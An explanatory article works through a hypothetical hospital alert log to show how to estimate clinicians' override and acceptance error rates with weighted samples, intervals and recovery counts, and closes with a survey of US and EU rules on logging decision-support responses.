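Suppose a hospital's log contains 10,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 9,000 and accepted 1,000. Reviewers take a random sample of 200 from each group and judge whether each alert was right for the patient. For simplicity, overriding a right alert or accepting a wrong one always counts as a mistake. The reviewers find 20 mistakes among the sampled overrides and 100 among the sampled acceptances.

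Each reviewed override represents 45 overrides in the log (9,000 / 200), while each reviewed acceptance represents five acceptances. The estimated number of mistakes is therefore 20 × 45 = 900 for overrides and 100 × 5 = 500 for acceptances. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert right | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Alert wrong | 500 | 8,100 | 8,600 |
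| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

These counts give five different error rates, each of which answers a different question. The last column gives rough 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Calculation | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is an override a mistake? | 900 / 9,000 | 10% | 6–14% |
| How often is an acceptance a mistake? | 500 / 1,000 | 50% | 43–57% |
| How often do clinicians override a right alert? | 900 / 1,400 | 64% | 54–74% |
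| How often do clinicians accept a wrong alert? | 500 / 8,600 | 5.8% | 5.1–6.7% |
| How often is the response to any alert a mistake? | 1,400 / 10,000 | 14% | 10–18% |

A reliability analyst would normally want the third and fourth rates. The human error probability is 64% when a correct warning appears and 5.8% when the software gives bad advice.

The first two rates can help a pharmacist decide whether to double-check overrides or acceptances, since one in ten overrides and one in two acceptances are mistakes. But the rates aren't human error probabilities for responding to an alert, because their denominators depend on what the clinicians chose to do.

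The share of overrides that are mistakes transfers badly to other hospitals because it depends on how often the alerts are right. If 50% of alerts were right instead of 14%, and clinicians judged them just as well, about 41% of overrides would be mistakes instead of 10%.

Even the third and fourth rates may not transfer perfectly, since people respond more readily to alerts they have learned to trust. Anyone reporting these rates should at least state how often the alerts were right.

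#### Why the weights matter

If an analyst pooled the 400 reviewed cases without applying the weights, the error rate would come out as 30% (120 mistakes in 400 cases) instead of 14%. The miss rate would come out as 17% instead of 64%, because clinicians overrode only 20 of the 120 right alerts in the sample.

Drawing 400 alerts at random from the whole log would make weights unnecessary, but the sample would contain only about 40 acceptances. Sampling overrides and acceptances separately gives a much better estimate of how often acceptances were mistakes.

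Whether to review more overrides or more acceptances depends on which rate the analyst needs. Most of the uncertainty in the 64% comes from the overrides, where the estimate is based on only 20 mistakes. Reviewing another 200 overrides would narrow its interval from 54–74% to about 57–71% if the proportions stayed the same, while reviewing another 200 acceptances would barely change it. Extra acceptances would help more with the 5.8% rate of following wrong alerts.

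#### What the intervals leave out

The intervals treat each reviewed alert as an independent piece of evidence. Alerts about the same patient, or answered by the same clinician, tend to have similar outcomes, which makes the sample less informative than it looks. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

where *k* is the number of reviewed alerts per clinician and ρ measures how similar one clinician's responses are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 200 overrides came from 40 clinicians with five each, and ρ were 0.2, the variance would be 1.8 times as large. The 200 reviews would be worth about 111 independent ones, and the interval for mistaken overrides would widen from 6–14% to about 4–16%.

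Using at most one alert per patient would reduce the problem, but the result would be an error rate per patient instead of per alert.

The intervals are also valid only if the reviewers were right, and reviewers often disagree. The hospital could at least keep the clinician's response from influencing the reviewers' verdict on the alert by mixing overrides with acceptances and showing reviewers only what was in the chart when the alert appeared. A second reviewer could then use the later notes to judge whether the response made sense.

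### Reviewing only the overrides

Most chart reviews would stop after the first 200 cases in this example. The hospital would know that about 10% of overrides were mistakes, and might report this as its human error rate. It would have no estimate of how many of the 1,000 accepted alerts were right.

| | If every acceptance was correct | If every acceptance was a mistake | With both groups reviewed |
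|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts overridden | 900 of 1,900 (47%) | 900 of 900 (100%) | 900 of 1,400 (64%) |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 0 of 8,100 (0%) | 1,000 of 9,100 (11%) | 500 of 8,600 (5.8%) |
| All mistakes, per alert | 9% | 19% | 14% |

The review of overrides shows that clinicians overrode a large share of the correct alerts. Allowing for sampling error in the 10% figure lowers the minimum for that share from 47% to about 34%, which is still far above 10%. But the rate of mistaken acceptances remains unknown, and it may matter more when a hospital introduces a persuasive new tool.

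Reviewing the acceptances also takes little work in this case, because there are only 1,000 of them and 200 reviews cover a fifth. At a hospital where clinicians accept nearly everything, the few overrides would be easier to review.

### What the hospital has to add

An alert log already contains some of the information an analyst needs.

| Needed | In the log | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for error | Every alert shown | A sample of cases with no alert |
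| Response | First response and its time | Later changes to the order or treatment, with a deadline |
| Correct answer | Nothing | Verdicts on samples of overrides and acceptances |
| Conditions | Time of day, number of recent alerts, earlier showings of the same alert | Staffing, interruptions, what the clinician knew |

Counting later corrections can lower the estimate considerably. Suppose that in 5 of the 20 mistaken overrides, the doctor or a pharmacist corrected the order within an hour, before the patient took the drug. After weighting, these 5 represent 225 of the 900 mistaken overrides. The first response to a right alert would still be wrong 64% of the time, but the mistake would remain uncorrected in only 675 of 1,400 cases, or 48%. Reliability analysts call such a correction a recovery. They should record recoveries separately, because a hospital with the same alerts but fewer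 pharmacists may correct fewer mistakes.

The log can also help estimate how conditions affect errors. An analyst could count the alerts each clinician had received in the previous hour and use that count to divide the log into busy and quiet periods. Override rates alone wouldn't show whether workload causes mistakes, so reviewers would need to check samples of overrides and acceptances from both periods for errors.

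Suppose clinicians missed 50% of correct alerts in quiet periods and 75% in busy ones. The probability of a miss would be 1.5 times as high in busy periods, but the odds would be three times as high (3 to 1 instead of 1 to 1). Odds are more useful for adjusting an error probability that is already large. Doubling a 64% miss rate gives an impossible result above 100%, while doubling its odds gives 78%. The difference between periods may not be due to workload alone, because busy periods may also bring sicker patients or less experienced staff.

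#### Sampling the silent cases

To estimate how often clinicians and software together miss a danger, an analyst also has to look at cases with no alert. Suppose the software in the example checked another 90,000 orders without showing an alert, and reviewers find that five of a random sample of 500 should have triggered one. That suggests about 900 missed dangers, compared with 1,400 that the software caught.

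The estimate depends on five cases, so the true number could plausibly range from about 400 to 2,100. Reviewers could improve the estimate by dividing the silent orders into groups and checking more of the risky ones, such as those for patients with failing kidneys or several new drugs. They would then weight each group by its size, as with the overrides.

When the software gives no alert for a danger, reviewers should also record whether the clinician noticed it unaided. The missing alert is a software error, and the clinician has made an error only if they missed a problem they should have recognised without an alert. The miss rate for these cases needs its own denominator, because adding them to the 1,400 correct alerts would mix responding to a warning with spotting a problem without one.

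### What the law requires systems to record

US federal certification rules cover some of the fields in a response log. The 2024 rule from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, requires certified record software to let users give feedback on evidence-based decision support and to make that feedback available for export. Each entry must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. The required fields don't include a patient identifier or whether the response was correct, so a reviewer might need other data to find the right chart. The requirement doesn't cover predictive tools such as sepsis models.

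The feedback requirement probably remains in force. When ASTP/ONC (now ONC) proposed loosening the certification rules in December 2025, it renumbered the paragraph containing the requirement instead of deleting it. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October. The rule ends developers' duties to disclose how predictive tools were built and tested and to manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that these changes take effect on 28 December 2026. It recommends that hospitals write the lost disclosures into their contracts and keep their own records of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took.

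The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026* explains that the logs must allow someone to reconstruct events and identify risky situations. Such logs could preserve the alert and the response, but the requirement doesn't extend to judging whether either was right. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt. A simple list of drug interactions may not count as AI.

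Agent Liability EU notes that organisations using high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, though other laws may require longer. Six months is short for this kind of study, because a hospital that deleted its logs then couldn't compare winter with summer, or go back to sample the acceptances after a review of overrides raised concerns.
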